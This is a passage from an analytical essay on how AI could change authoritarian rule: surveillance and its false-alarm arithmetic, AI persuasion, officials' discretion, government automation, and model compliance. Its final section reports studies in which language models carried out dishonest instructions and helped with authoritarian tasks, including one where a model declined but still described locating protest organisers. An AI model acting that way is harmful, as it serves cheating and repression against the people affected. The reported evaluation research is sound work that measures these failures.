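Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied a later technology, facial-recognition AI, and found signs that it did replace some police work. They combined three million Chinese government contracts with news-based records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. The contracts showed which prefectures bought the technology for their police, and when.

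Local unrest led to more purchases. In the study, about 18 more incidents in a prefecture were followed by perhaps 0.7 of an extra contract in the next quarter. That is a rise in purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations for a rise in unrest of one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies.

It is harder to find out whether the technology then reduced unrest, because places that expect trouble buy more of it. A simple comparison could therefore make facial recognition look as though it causes protests. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which police departments don't control. Some weather conditions make protests more likely, especially on days when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. They tested whether the same conditions led to less unrest in places that already had more police AI.

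An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter, and a comparable increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by about half. Neither cameras alone nor AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had this effect, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects richer or better-run local governments.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The basic estimate is only weakly significant, though it becomes stronger with some added controls. Police purchases of AI were not random, as the weather was, so prefectures with a lot of police AI may have differed in ways the study did not measure. Most importantly, the study counts local incidents, very few of which could have threatened the Communist Party's rule. Beraja and colleagues explicitly do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

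The study found that a year after police departments bought the technology, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. The ruler therefore needed fewer people on the street but some new ones to interpret the technology's results.

### What governments have bought since

These studies end before language models could read ordinary conversation well. Chinese internet companies used to employ thousands of people to catch what their filters missed, according to The Insider. When filters blocked a word for censorship, users wrote "river crab", which sounds like it in Chinese, and only a human could see what they meant. Others turned text into images and flipped them upside down.

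The Insider writes that Chinese models can now catch such tricks, understand sarcasm and transcribe voice messages, so companies keep people mainly to train the systems and decide the most delicate political cases. It also describes police systems that combine location records, payments and camera footage, and raise an alarm when someone unfolds a banner. These claims fit what language models can do, but the article is better evidence of what the authorities are trying to do than of how well it works, because it does not measure how often the Chinese systems are right or how many censors they have replaced.

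Governments with far fewer engineers can buy much of the equipment. In 2018 the Chinese company CloudWalk reportedly agreed to supply facial recognition to Zimbabwe's security services (Feldstein 2019, *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression*). According to Bencherif's summary, a March 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network found that 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI-powered surveillance, including over $470 million by Nigeria. Chinese firms and banks supplied or financed much of the equipment, which includes cameras, number-plate readers and facial recognition.

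The governments usually say the cameras are for fighting crime, but the researchers found little evidence that they reduce it. The cameras were clustered in neighbourhoods where opposition parties organise or people have protested, which suggests that they are meant to monitor opposition and protest. Neither their locations nor the spending on them shows how many protests they have prevented, but Bencherif believes that many people now stay at home because they know a camera might identify them.

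Fear of being watched may also wear off. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that surveillance in China makes people follow rules in everyday life, partly because they monitor themselves and one another. But over time, people get used to it and reassess what will happen if they disobey. A ruler who relies on people believing he sees everything has to punish enough of them to sustain that belief.

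### When most of the accused are innocent

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that better technology will not give rulers the control they hope for. One of their reasons is that organisers are rare, so even a very accurate system that searches a whole population for them will mostly flag people who are not organisers.

Suppose a country of 16 million has 16,000 organisers, or one person in a thousand. A system flags 99% of them and 1% of everyone else. It finds 15,840 organisers but flags 159,840 other people, so only about 9% of the people on the list are organisers.

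The ruler can demand stronger evidence before the system flags anyone. This reduces false alarms but misses more opponents, a trade-off that Anastasopoulos and Lian call the calibration dilemma. If the stricter setting wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary people but finds only 70% of organisers, the list becomes much more accurate and 4,800 organisers go undetected.

A second check could help more, for example if another system examined everyone on the first list using different information, with the same 99% and 1% rates.

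| Method | Organisers flagged | Other people flagged | Organisers as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 15,840 | 159,840 | 9% |
| One check with a stricter setting | 11,200 | 15,984 | 41% |
| Two checks with unrelated errors | 15,682 | 1,598 | 91% |
| Two checks, the second clearing only half of the innocent | 15,682 | 79,920 | 16% |

With two good checks, the list of flagged people changes from mostly innocent people to mostly organisers, and cheap language models make the second check affordable. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. Processing power can't make organisers more common, but a lower rate of false alarms greatly increases the share of flagged people who are organisers.

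The improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes. Someone who studies protest movements, or whose brother is an activist, may look suspicious to both checks for the same reason. If the second check clears only half of the innocent people, organisers still make up 16% of the list.

Humans could also do the second check. If each case took one person a day, the Stasi's full-time staff could have worked through all 175,680 names in about two days. But if the system produced as many new names every day, the ruler would need almost twice as many staff just to check them. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that human checks can cancel out much of the time and labour saved by automation.

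A ruler might not care that most of the people on his list are innocent. He could jail all of them, about 1.1% of the population, or impose lighter penalties such as travel bans and warnings. But Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that punishing innocent people creates resentment and teaches the population that obedience won't keep them safe.

In the example, though, obedience is still much safer than organising, because an ordinary person has a 1% chance of appearing on the list and an organiser has a 99% chance. Even if nine in ten people on the list are not organisers, it can still frighten almost anyone who is thinking of organising. False alarms seriously burden the police and anger people, but they do little to weaken deterrence until ordinary people face nearly as much risk as organisers.

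### Sudden reversals and false data

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main historical example is China's response to Covid. Phone apps gave each person a coloured health code, and a red one could keep someone at home. The system put people in quarantine by mistake and gave them no workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned codes red to stop bank customers from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings.

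That November, people in many cities protested the lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no forbidden words to remove. On 7 December, the government dropped many of its restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern "threshold whiplash", in which rulers tighten control until it provokes a backlash and then suddenly loosen it.

The case supports only part of their argument. Health codes were tools for enforcing quarantine, not for predicting who was disloyal. Economic and administrative strain also pushed the government to change course. It relaxed the health rules but not its political control, and the authorities later detained or pressured some of the protesters. The protests show that a closely watched population can still help force a change of policy, but they did not threaten the leaders' hold on office for long.

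In Iran, AI surveillance has not freed the government from needing people willing to shoot. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI-driven cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but many women kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

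A ruler can also misjudge the country because frightened people give him false information. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI can make this worse. People who fear punishment praise the government in public, so a model trained on what they write will overestimate their loyalty. The ruler then sees no reason to change an unpopular policy, and anger grows without his knowing until an uprising surprises him.

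Anastasopoulos and Lian note that local officials may hide incidents when their superiors demand stability and exaggerate threats when their superiors demand vigilance. A risk score that a model produces from these officials' reports can look more reliable than the reports themselves. Companies that sell surveillance systems also have reason to overstate how accurate those systems are.

People can fake praise for the president, but it is much harder to fake where they sleep, what they buy and who they talk to. A ruler who can read private messages also relies less on what local officials choose to tell him. Citizens can leave their phones at home or speak in code, but this makes organising slower and harder, which itself helps the ruler.

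The argument about false data is most convincing about the public mood. A ruler who wants to arrest organisers needs to know who is meeting whom, but to anticipate a mass uprising he needs to know how millions of people would behave if they stopped being afraid, which many of them don't know themselves. Surveillance may therefore let him break up every organised group and still leave him unprepared for an unorganised revolt, such as one that follows a deadly fire or a sudden rise in food prices, and he would then need soldiers or machines to suppress it.

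### AI as a persuader

Rulers who could change people's minds would have less need to watch or frighten them. There is now good evidence that AI can persuade people in written conversation better than skilled humans can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 7,000 participants, run for the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

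In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions, who helped choose the topics and had paid time to prepare. They moved opinions about 8 points compared with a conversation about something unrelated, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the humans did. In a later experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

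The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much information it could provide. It wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

These are large effects for one short conversation, but they don't show that a government could control what a nation thinks. The participants had agreed to take part and read the replies, whereas most citizens can ignore a government chatbot. They rated the proposals right after the conversation, and nobody was arguing the other side. A ruler may also have to defend claims that people can check against their own lives, such as a claim that prices have not risen. People may trust a message less if they know it comes from the government.

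Propaganda campaigns also still employ people. In February 2026, OpenAI blocked a user who had tried to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. According to The Insider, the case exposed a secret Chinese network with thousands of bots and hundreds of employees.

A ruler's advantage in persuasion would depend heavily on whether his opponents also had good models and could reach the same people. If they did, each side could answer the other at length, and the speed that let models beat the debaters would favour neither. To keep his advantage, the ruler would have to block rival messages or deny his opponents access to capable models, so he would still need censorship and the means to enforce it.

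## Officials and lawyers

A ruler can do little with a list of protest organisers until someone opens files on them, finds an offence to charge them with and obtains warrants that police and prison governors will accept. Civil servants and government lawyers do this work, and almost every order leaves them some room to interpret, delay, soften or refuse it.

### What officials do with an order

Many orders are too vague to carry out as given. A president may order tougher enforcement against tax evasion, but officials decide which of several million returns to check. An official who dislikes an order can read it narrowly or send it for another legal review.

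An official can also ask for the order in writing. In Britain, the most senior official in a ministry must request a written direction from the minister before spending money in a way that looks improper or wasteful. The top official at the Home Office did this in April 2022 over the plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. The home secretary gave the direction and the plan went ahead, but the public knew that her own ministry doubted the plan's value for money.

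Some officials refuse more quietly. In 1972 Richard Nixon's White House gave the head of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) a list of political enemies to investigate. The IRS head took the list to the Treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing, so he locked it in a safe. Nixon could have dismissed either man. But according to *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026), on the blog Point of Order, both believed they had their own duty to carry out the law faithfully, and the IRS had a strong tradition of independence to support them.

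Officials also tell outsiders what the government is doing. Mark Felt, the FBI's second-in-command, secretly helped newspaper reporters investigate the Watergate scandal. Government lawyers can warn judges, who rely on them to be truthful. The partisan news site Raw Story reported in *DOJ scrambles for last loyal Trump prosecutor* (2026) that in November 2026 the US Justice Department tried to limit what three Chicago prosecutors who had broken ranks could tell a judge in a misconduct case.

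Resigning is the most visible way for an official to protest, but it leaves them unable to delay or warn from inside, and it lets the ruler choose a replacement.

### Why autocrats need lawyers

Taking over an opponent's company is more complicated for an autocrat than having the opponent shot. In 2003 Russian police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the main owner of the oil company Yukos. Tax officials then sent the company enormous bills, a court let the state seize its largest subsidiary to pay them, and the subsidiary passed to a state oil company through an auction. At each step, lawyers produced a document that a bank, a registry or a buyer could act on without asking what the president wanted.

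Autocrats also use law to make promises that people will believe. Egypt's government set up a constitutional court in 1979, partly to reassure investors who remembered earlier nationalisations. The court could reassure them only if it was able to rule against the government. It later struck down election laws and forced the dissolution of parliament. The government eventually brought it under control by appointing a more compliant chief justice and additional judges.

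An autocrat needs lawyers most when he wants something from people he can't easily frighten, such as foreign lenders, but he needs very little law to arrest someone in secret.

### How much resistance achieves

There seems to be no database of officials' refusals comparable to Stephan and Chenoweth's data on uprisings. One would be hard to build, because successful refusals may stay secret for years, while mass resignations make the news even when they change nothing.

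Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, studied how US federal officials work under a president they probably voted against, by matching personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Career officials did not leave in large numbers when the presidency changed parties. But when procurement officers served under a president of the other party, the cost overruns on their contracts were about 8% larger than average. The researchers found signs of low morale rather than sabotage. The officers' work on routine contracts is weak evidence of how they would treat an unlawful order.

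Being able to replace officials who refuse makes a ruler much more likely to get his way, as a simple calculation suggests. Suppose a political prosecution has to pass through six officials, each with an 80% chance of going along. Troops can clear a city even if some of them disobey, but a single official's refusal stops the prosecution, so it succeeds only 26% of the time. If the ruler can make one replacement at each step, with someone just as likely to refuse, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole case 78%. Refusals then mostly delay a case rather than stop it.

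### Who took over when officials refused

In September 2025 Erik Siebert, the chief federal prosecutor for eastern Virginia, resigned amid pressure to charge two of President Trump's adversaries, the former FBI director James Comey and New York's attorney general, Letitia James. The Independent's *DOJ swiftly fires lawyer chosen to take over from Trump pick* reported that he was effectively forced out. Career prosecutors also opposed charging Comey, and the legal deadline to charge him was close, according to Law & Crime's *Comey catches DOJ saying one thing to bury Jack Smith's report*.

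Trump quickly found a replacement in Lindsey Halligan, a White House aide and his former personal lawyer, who had never prosecuted a case. She obtained both indictments and was the only prosecutor to sign them. In November a judge ruled that her appointment was unlawful and dismissed both cases. Prosecutors tried and failed to indict James again, and by March 2026 they had not re-indicted either her or Comey, as Law & Crime noted in *Pam Bondi's time travel meant she 'obtained and signed' Comey, James indictments*.

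The Justice Department calls the flaw in Halligan's appointment a paperwork mistake at most and points out that grand juries approved the charges. Foretek (2026), in *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*, reports that two of the three judges at a September 2026 appeal hearing seemed to agree that the improper appointment doomed the cases. The government's lawyer conceded at the hearing that his reading of the law would let a president appoint one temporary prosecutor after another without the Senate's consent, The Daily Beast reported in *Goon Grilled by Judges Over Trump's Beauty Queen Prosecutor*, citing Politico.

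The refusals left Trump with an inexperienced prosecutor whose appointment a judge could reject. This protected the defendants only because the court was independent.

In Minnesota, the government ran short of prosecutors. Six career prosecutors resigned on one day in January 2026, including the second-in-command, who had led dozens of fraud cases. Two sources told CBS News that they resigned because of pressure to investigate the widow of Renee Good, whom an immigration officer had shot dead (*"Darkest day" for rule of law*). Within weeks the office had about half its usual 60 to 70 lawyers. The department filled gaps with prosecutors from nearby districts and with lawyers from the military and the immigration service, many of whom had little courtroom experience, according to The Daily Beast's *Prosecutors Threaten Resignation Exodus Over Handling of Protester Killings*, which cites CBS.

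A network of former employees estimates that more than 6,400 people left the Justice Department as a whole in 2025, including over 230 whom it fired (Associated Press, *Inside a year of firings that have shaken the Trump Justice Department*, 2026). The department still had roughly 108,000 staff at the end of the year and says it hired thousands of career lawyers, so it has lost experience more than the ability to operate.

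Pakistan's military ruler, Pervez Musharraf, was faster to replace those who refused, and he replaced more of them. In November 2007 he suspended the constitution and demanded a new oath from senior judges. About 60 refused or were not invited to take it. He appointed a new chief justice the same day, and the new court soon approved his disputed re-election as president. But thousands of lawyers boycotted the courts and marched, his allies lost the next election, and he resigned in August 2008. The chief justice he had removed returned to office in 2009.

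Musharraf got the ruling he wanted from his new judges. The refusals hurt him by giving a wider movement a cause, and that movement depended on lawyers and voters he had not replaced.

AI would have helped the government more in Minnesota than in Virginia. Models that can read evidence and draft motions would let 30 inexperienced lawyers do more of the work of 60 experienced ones. In Virginia, a model could not have made Halligan's appointment lawful, though it would probably have caught the error in her indictment of James, which placed Brooklyn in New Jersey, according to The Daily Beast. However, a ruler with capable models might need only one loyal, properly appointed lawyer per office, instead of dozens who agree to work on the case.

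### A president in every office

Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and "nothing will happen." The law professor Alan Rozenshtein recalls this in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), a lecture on how AI could concentrate power in the presidency. The "unitary executive" is the constitutional theory that all US executive power belongs to the president, so he must be able to control everyone who uses it. Rozenshtein argues that until now such control was impossible in practice, because one person can't supervise nearly 3 million employees in about 400 agencies.

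He describes five mechanisms. Four of them extend what a president can do: permanent emergencies, automated law enforcement, mass government messaging, and secret military operations too fast for anyone to oversee. The fifth gives the president control over how officials use these powers.

That control would begin with monitoring. In early 2025 the Trump administration offered federal employees a choice between accepting new conditions and resigning. Its cost-cutting office, DOGE, used an openly available model from Meta to sort the replies. The administration later emailed staff to ask what they had accomplished that week, and DOGE used AI to assess whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein infers that the same technology could examine every government email for loyalty or dissent.

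The next step would be a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and posts to predict what he would want. Officials would run each memo through it before acting. Rozenshtein estimates that a president has time for 20 or 30 major issues, but the model could also produce his "opinion" on wetland permits or organic food labels. The president would periodically review a sample of its decisions to keep it accurate.

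This last part is practical because the president only has to review a sample. If he reads 200 decisions chosen at random and agrees with all of them, he can be 95% confident that the model gets fewer than about 1.5% wrong by his standards. The sample doesn't have to grow with the number of decisions, so an afternoon or two of reading could cover a million. But an error rate of 1.5% would still mean 15,000 wrong decisions, and a rare, important mistake would probably not appear in the sample.

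Rozenshtein's account is less convincing on whether the president himself would gain all this power. A president who has never thought about organic labels has no preference for a model to discover, so the model's answer would depend on how someone trained and prompted it. The staff who maintain the model could then settle thousands of questions in his name. Power would still be concentrated, but a few technical aides would hold part of it.

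Officials would also learn to write memos that score well. A model that reads only documents can't easily detect when an inspector reports a site visit that never happened. Rozenshtein says all of this is possible with today's tools or will be within a few years, but his examples are of sorting emails and assessing jobs. They show that an administration was willing to let AI judge its staff, not that it could use AI to direct them in detail.

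### Substitution task by task

Drafting decrees is the easiest work to hand over to AI. A model can draft one in minutes, without the ruler involving a lawyer who might leak it. But a good government lawyer also warns the ruler when a decree contradicts another law or when foreign courts will ignore it. A ruler who wants decrees that work therefore needs a model that flags the same problems. He can then keep those problems private, which is harder when a lawyer knows about them and might feel obliged to tell others.

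Choosing whom to audit involves more discretion, because no tax office can audit everyone. A ruler who controls the criteria of an automated selection system could raise the risk scores of people who donate to certain charities, without needing an IRS chief to accept a list of enemies. Few auditors would know why those people had been selected.

Rozenshtein worries that AI could detect every violation and so end the discretion that lets officials show mercy. His example is a system that identifies every foreigner who has overstayed a visa and automatically starts proceedings against each. But no state has enough courts and prisons to punish every offence, so someone will still choose whom to spare. A ruler with a file on nearly everyone can make that choice himself, which gives every citizen a reason not to annoy him.

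Decisions on benefits and visas are repetitive, which makes them attractive to automate but also means that one mistake can harm many people. From 2015 Australia's "Robodebt" scheme calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income, and it wrongly pursued more than 400,000 people. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method was unlawful without new legislation, but senior officials went ahead. Staff had previously checked roughly 20,000 cases a year by hand. The automated system could raise that many in a week, so the public had far less time to notice the error before it spread. In 2020 Britain's Home Office stopped using a tool that sorted visa applicants partly by nationality, after campaigners challenged the tool in court.

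In preparing a prosecution, AI models can search bank records, summarise interviews and propose charges, but a person still has to question frightened witnesses and appear before a judge. In an open society, courts also require a lawful official to take responsibility for the case. An autocrat can abolish that requirement, though foreign courts may then refuse to extradite people he has charged.

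Internal monitoring could change all of these jobs at once. Officials can resist by delaying or losing files because a superior can't tell resistance from ordinary slowness. If software records how long every file sits on every desk, an official who takes three times as long with political cases stands out. She can still refuse openly or resign, but either would end her career. Even a crude system might therefore end much of the quiet resistance without any officials being replaced.

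### What governments had automated by late 2026

The United Arab Emirates, a hereditary autocracy, has the most ambitious published plan for using AI in government. In 2026 it announced that half of federal government sectors, services and operations would use AI agents, which carry out chains of tasks with little supervision, within two years. The plan covers "autonomous execution and decision-making," and the government will assess ministers on how quickly they adopt it, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*.

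The UAE government launched its first four federal AI agents in May, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (The National, 2026) describes them as mostly helping staff work faster. Officials have also identified ten areas for further use, including legislative affairs and internal audit, according to Zawya's *UAE Government holds agentic AI workshop with participation of 50 federal entities*.

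The United Arab Emirates already uses AI for routine government services. The state news agency WAM reports in *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) that Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform automatically renews some licences and handles 95% of requests with AI, and that the emirate of Ajman completed its first trade-licence renewal by an AI agent in July. WAM also says that other services are still in development and that humans keep oversight "where required." These are the government's own claims, and they don't include how many requests AI decided without a person or how many it refused.

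This automation has probably reduced the public's leverage only a little so far, because routine tasks such as renewing a bakery's licence don't depend on a clerk's conscience. The infrastructure may matter more, because a government that runs its services on one platform can change a rule everywhere at once. In November the cabinet approved FedAI, a single platform on which federal bodies will develop and run their agents, as The National reported in *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026).

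The minister in charge, Mohammad Al Gergawi, insists that AI does not replace people. He also compared an agent to a team member who does tasks "exactly the way you want them done" (WAM's *Al Gergawi*, 2026), which is a fair description of an official without discretion.

The United States has no comparable target, but its agencies use AI widely. The federal inventory listed 3,611 uses in April 2026, 1,818 of them in operation or being piloted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. A tool that summarises emails counts the same as one that selects people for investigation, so the total is a poor measure of how much official judgement AI has replaced.

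### Six systems from Amsterdam to Xinjiang

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared how six systems were built and used. They examined ten stages, from the original idea through procurement, testing and oversight to current use. Their sources included audits, procurement notices, journalism, testimony and leaked screenshots. At each stage they looked for features that enable authoritarian practices, such as arresting people before they protest or keeping safeguards that exist only on paper.

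| System | Where | Purpose | What happened to human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Number-plate cameras | Police often log vague reasons for searches, so audits achieve little |
| Facial recognition vans | Britain | Finding suspects | Officers have wide discretion and follow inconsistent procedures |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | The city tested it, found bias and dropped it |
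| Lavender | Israel, used in Gaza | Identifying suspected militants as targets | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking that a target was male |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Identifying people to detain | Police combine data from many sources and use simple rules to decide detentions |
| Sfera | Moscow | Paying metro fares by face | Police used it to detain protesters, and the law exempts them from biometric privacy rules |

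Sania and colleagues expected the features to differ sharply between democracies and autocracies, but found many of them in both. Israel's army says its analysts verify that each target meets the requirements of international law, which conflicts with the reports of 20-second checks. If the reports are right, having a human in the process does not guarantee that anyone exercises judgement.

The study calls a system centralised if the executive controls it and it draws on many sources of data. By that definition, the Xinjiang and Moscow systems are the most centralised. In Moscow, a system that officials had introduced to speed up fare payments helped police find protesters without any metro employee having to agree to inform on passengers. People who had joined past demonstrations reported arrests before big public holidays. Flock's network is the most fragmented, because businesses, residents'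 associations and police forces run their own cameras. A president would find it hard to command such a network, but the fragmentation also makes it difficult to hold the network to account.

Sania and colleagues chose their cases partly because they had enough public information in English, and they looked for features that enable repression, leaving those that prevent it for later work. Finding such features in all six systems is therefore not very surprising, and it does not show that the systems had similar effects. Amsterdam's system was the only one that a government formally dismantled, and officials there could point to test results showing that it performed worse than the existing process. But the American and British systems were still expanding, like those in Russia and China.

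The Xinjiang case also suggests that rulers may not need better AI to control a population. The platform uses advanced cameras, but simple rules written by officials determine whom the police detain. A ruler who doesn't mind detaining innocent people can replace an official's judgement with crude software.

### When discretion protects the wrong people

Discretion lets officials refuse unjust orders, but it has also protected officials who abused it. Before 1965, county registrars in the American South used their discretion in grading literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. The Voting Rights Act suspended the tests and let the federal government send its own examiners. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black citizens who were registered rose from about 7% to about 60% in two years. In this case, the federal government made people freer by taking discretion away from local officials.

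Corrupt officials take bribes to use their discretion in the payer's favour. In *Obtaining a Driver's License in India* (2007), Bertrand and colleagues randomly offered some applicants in Delhi a bonus for getting a licence quickly. These applicants were more likely than others to pay bribes through agents and to get a licence without being able to drive. A machine that scored the driving test and issued the licence would give the agents less to sell.

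Elected leaders also object that voters chose them expecting their policies to take effect, so an unelected official who blocks those policies overrules the voters. The US Supreme Court has relied on this reasoning in cases about the president's power over officials. Rozenshtein argues that if the president is the only official whom the whole nation elects, then by this reasoning an AI model that applies his preferences to every decision should be the height of democracy. He considers that conclusion absurd and attributes it to a flaw in the theory. He suggests that bureaucratic friction may help prevent tyranny.

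But officials can slow lawful policies as well as unlawful ones. If a president wins an election on stricter environmental rules, officials who dislike the rules can delay them for years. Nixon's IRS chief was justified in refusing to cooperate because the White House wanted to use the agency to punish its enemies. Disliking Nixon's tax policy would not have justified his refusal.

### Which discretion to keep

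What officials use their discretion for is a better test than how much of it they have. An official who takes bribes to decide which qualified applicant gets a licence first is serving only himself, whereas refusing to invent a charge protects both the accused and the voters, who never authorised it. Rosenblum and Hills (2026), in *Presidential Administration After Arthrex*, look for a similar line in US law, between cases where a president may direct officials to carry out his policies and those where the law may limit him to supervising them. The line is hard to draw when a policy is itself a way of punishing opponents, such as an apparently neutral audit campaign that falls on their charities.

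Governments could in principle let machines approve routine applications but require a named person to sign every refusal, audit or criminal charge. A corrupt clerk would then have fewer approvals to sell, and a prosecutor could still refuse to bring a charge.

The officials who carry out a ruler's orders are often also the people who could expose abuses. Suppose a thousand clerks renew business licences, and the ruler wants to shut down 200 shops whose owners fund the opposition. Dozens of clerks would see the pattern, and one might call a journalist. If renewal were automated, a single engineer could change a rule, and the 200 owners would receive a notice that their applications needed further review. Automation would remove the clerks as witnesses, even though they may never have thought of themselves as a check on power.

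An open society could deliberately replace those witnesses. It could log every change to the rules, give auditors and courts access to the logs, and protect engineers who report abuse. Software that rejects unlawful instructions might also help, if governments can make it reliable. These protections would catch some things that clerks miss, because a log records a rule change even if it made nobody uneasy. But rulers who needed clerks had witnesses whether they wanted them or not, whereas somebody has to insist on audit logs and keep insisting when a later government finds them inconvenient.

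## Would the machines obey, and whom?

A ruler who replaces a thousand tax clerks with an AI model no longer needs the clerks to obey him. But somebody still has to operate the model, and that person could refuse. The model itself might refuse an order, as some models already refuse requests from the public. The company that made it might forbid the use or cut off the supply. The ruler is free of the risk of refusal only if the operator, the model and the company all comply, or if he can do without any that won't.

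### The person at the controls

A ruler can choose operators for their loyalty, since he needs only a few. Working through a machine may also make it easier for them to do things they would otherwise avoid. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had 597 people report ten die rolls and paid them one US cent per point reported, so they could earn more by lying.

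About 95% of people who reported their die rolls themselves were honest. Others had a machine report for them. Of these, about 75% were honest when they had to write a rule for each number on the die, about half when they chose example data to train the machine, and about 15% when they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

The dial let people profit from a lie without spelling it out. In the same way, an operator could tell a system to minimise unrest in a city and leave it to work out whose bank accounts to freeze. Nobody would have to order any particular account frozen, so a reluctant official would have no specific order to question or ask for in writing.

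The participants played for cents and saw no victim, so the percentages would surely differ in a secret police office. Köbis and colleagues also note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, but that evidence helps only if someone outside the ruler's circle can examine it.

### The same dishonest orders for people and models

Köbis and colleagues also compared how people and language models respond to dishonest instructions. They asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent who would report the die rolls for them. Some asked the agent to cheat as much as possible, which meant reporting a six every time. The researchers then paid 975 other people to follow the instructions and gave the same instructions to four language models.

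Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of the requests for full cheating. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98%.

In a second experiment, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, knowing that a 35% tax on it would go to the Red Cross. The models complied with about 60% of the instructions to declare nothing. Köbis and colleagues suggest that the models may have complied less often here because tax evasion is a well-known wrong. Across the two experiments, people complied with only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money.

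The researchers then added one of three warnings, either in the model's background instructions or at the end of the user's message. The first said in general terms that dishonesty is wrong, the second said that misreporting the rolls is dishonest, and the third prohibited misreporting. In the dice experiment, GPT-4 usually stopped cheating under any of the warnings. The three newer models still mostly cheated unless the prohibition came at the end of the user's message. A prohibition placed there would do little to restrain a ruler, because he or his operator writes the message and can leave it out.

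In another study, participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

### Requests to take or entrench power

The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Researchers have since tested newer models on requests closer to what a ruler might ask for.

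In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios inspired by the methods of authoritarian governments, such as building a mass surveillance system or targeting a company's critics. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. When Hall spread a request over several messages, Claude and GPT-5.4 still resisted every time, but DeepSeek always complied.

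These differences almost disappeared when he asked for routine changes to computer programs that plainly served an authoritarian purpose. All five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. Claude refused to improve code for identifying dissidents, but such refusals were very rare. Hall used AI models to score the answers and had not yet checked their scores against human ratings.

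*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on 576 requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's. None of the requests mentioned illegal or harmful methods.

| What the user wanted | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| To make someone else lose power | 14.5% |
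| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| To take power from an individual | 13.8% |
| To take power from a whole society | 41.3% |

The models were clearly more cautious when a whole society would lose power, but they still gave some help with almost six in ten of those requests. Helping is not necessarily a failure, since people can seek power by acceptable means.

The differences between models matter more to a ruler than their average refusal rate. One model refused 1% of the requests to shift power and another refused 35%, so a ruler who can choose his model can avoid most refusals. Martorell and colleagues ran these tests with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. In a preliminary check of eight models, switching it on made them refuse less often on average.

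A model may refuse a request and still help with it. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), a small case study, found that ChatGPT complied with 8 of 18 requests about disinformation and censorship. In one answer, it declined to help suppress dissidents but then described how a surveillance system could combine camera, phone and location data to find protest organisers.

### From a chat message to a military order

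We cannot infer from these tests how often machines would refuse the work of soldiers or officials, or how often people would. Participants in the dice experiment lost a little money by refusing, whereas a soldier may lose his life. But he may also be ordered to shoot a neighbour, which is much harder than misreporting a die roll.

Many of the machines a ruler would want cannot refuse orders. A drone that steers itself towards a target may recognise the target's shape without any information about who ordered the attack or why. Only a system that can interpret an order, such as a model that plans police operations or prepares prosecutions, could refuse it. Even that system may see too little of the plan to object, like the technician who changes batteries in a depot. Hall's coding requests show that models often fail to object even when the purpose is visible to them.

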